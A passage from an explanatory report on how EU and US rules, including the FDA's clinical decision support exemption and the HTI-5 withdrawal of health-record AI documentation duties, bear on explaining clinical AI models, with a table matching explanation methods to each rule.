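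Most clinical models fall outside these provisions because a doctor makes the final decision, but that may not always protect a hospital. In an earlier case, the same court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A court might treat a triage score similarly if staff almost always follow it, but it is unclear how far a ruling about lending applies to medicine.

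### American law

In the US, an explanation can help software avoid regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives guidance on a 2016 law that exempts some software for health professionals. According to the law firm commentary in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images or signals such as EEGs, so a chest X-ray model is a device however well its developers explain it.

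According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A points score would satisfy the condition most easily, since a doctor can redo the calculation. A black box with thorough documentation might also qualify, since most of the recommendations concern documentation, but a doctor who knows how developers validated a model still cannot review why it gave a particular patient a risk of 40%.

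According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA also considers that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. This limit is sensible because a nurse responding to a cardiac arrest alarm has no time to weigh the model's reasons. But the FDA has not defined "time-critical", so it is less clear whether the limit applies to a model that predicts deterioration within 24 hours. If software does not qualify for the exemption, the FDA regulates it as a device, and the main question becomes whether it is safe and effective. In practice, this is close to what London recommends.

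A separate rule covers predictive tools inside electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supply and give users 31 facts about it, including who paid for it, what data it learned from, how they validated it, and its known risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has withdrawn both duties in a rule called HTI-5. The new rule's main effective date is 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by GAO, Congress's audit office.

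ONC's proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed 14, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it still abolished the AI documentation completely. The $1.55 billion saving is for the whole rule, so it does not show what the documentation cost.

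According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the documentation during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety should be left to the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the documentation was really for the hospital teams who buy and oversee these tools. That objection is persuasive, because low use at the bedside suggests only that the documentation did little for clinicians, and the 31 facts were mainly meant for auditing. Hospitals can still require these facts in their purchase contracts, though small hospitals may have little power to insist.

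The discrimination rule is a partial substitute at best. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost did not use race, so a search for such inputs would have missed it. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

### Which methods could meet each rule

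None of these rules names a particular explanation method, and several can be met largely without one.

| Rule | Methods that could meet it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Pre-model documentation and test results, with an in-model or post-model explanation where users need one to interpret the output | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | In-model or post-model methods, together with training and a way to override the system | Same dates |
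| AI Act, Article 86 | A description of the system's role, with an in-model or post-model explanation of the decision | Annex III uses only |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An in-model explanation in plain words, or a post-model counterfactual | In force for automated decisions |
| FDA exemption | Pre-model documentation and test results; an in-model method gives the clearest basis for review | In force |
| US documentation for health records | Pre-model documentation and test results | Ends on 28 December 2026 |

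The European court's phrase "actually applied" comes closest to a legal demand for faithfulness. Article 14 of the AI Act refers only to the "interpretation tools and methods available" and sets no test for them. Its wording alone would not stop a developer from offering a heat map that barely changes when random numbers replace the network's weights. Technical standards written to support the Act could close this gap by requiring developers to report the results of deletion and randomisation tests.
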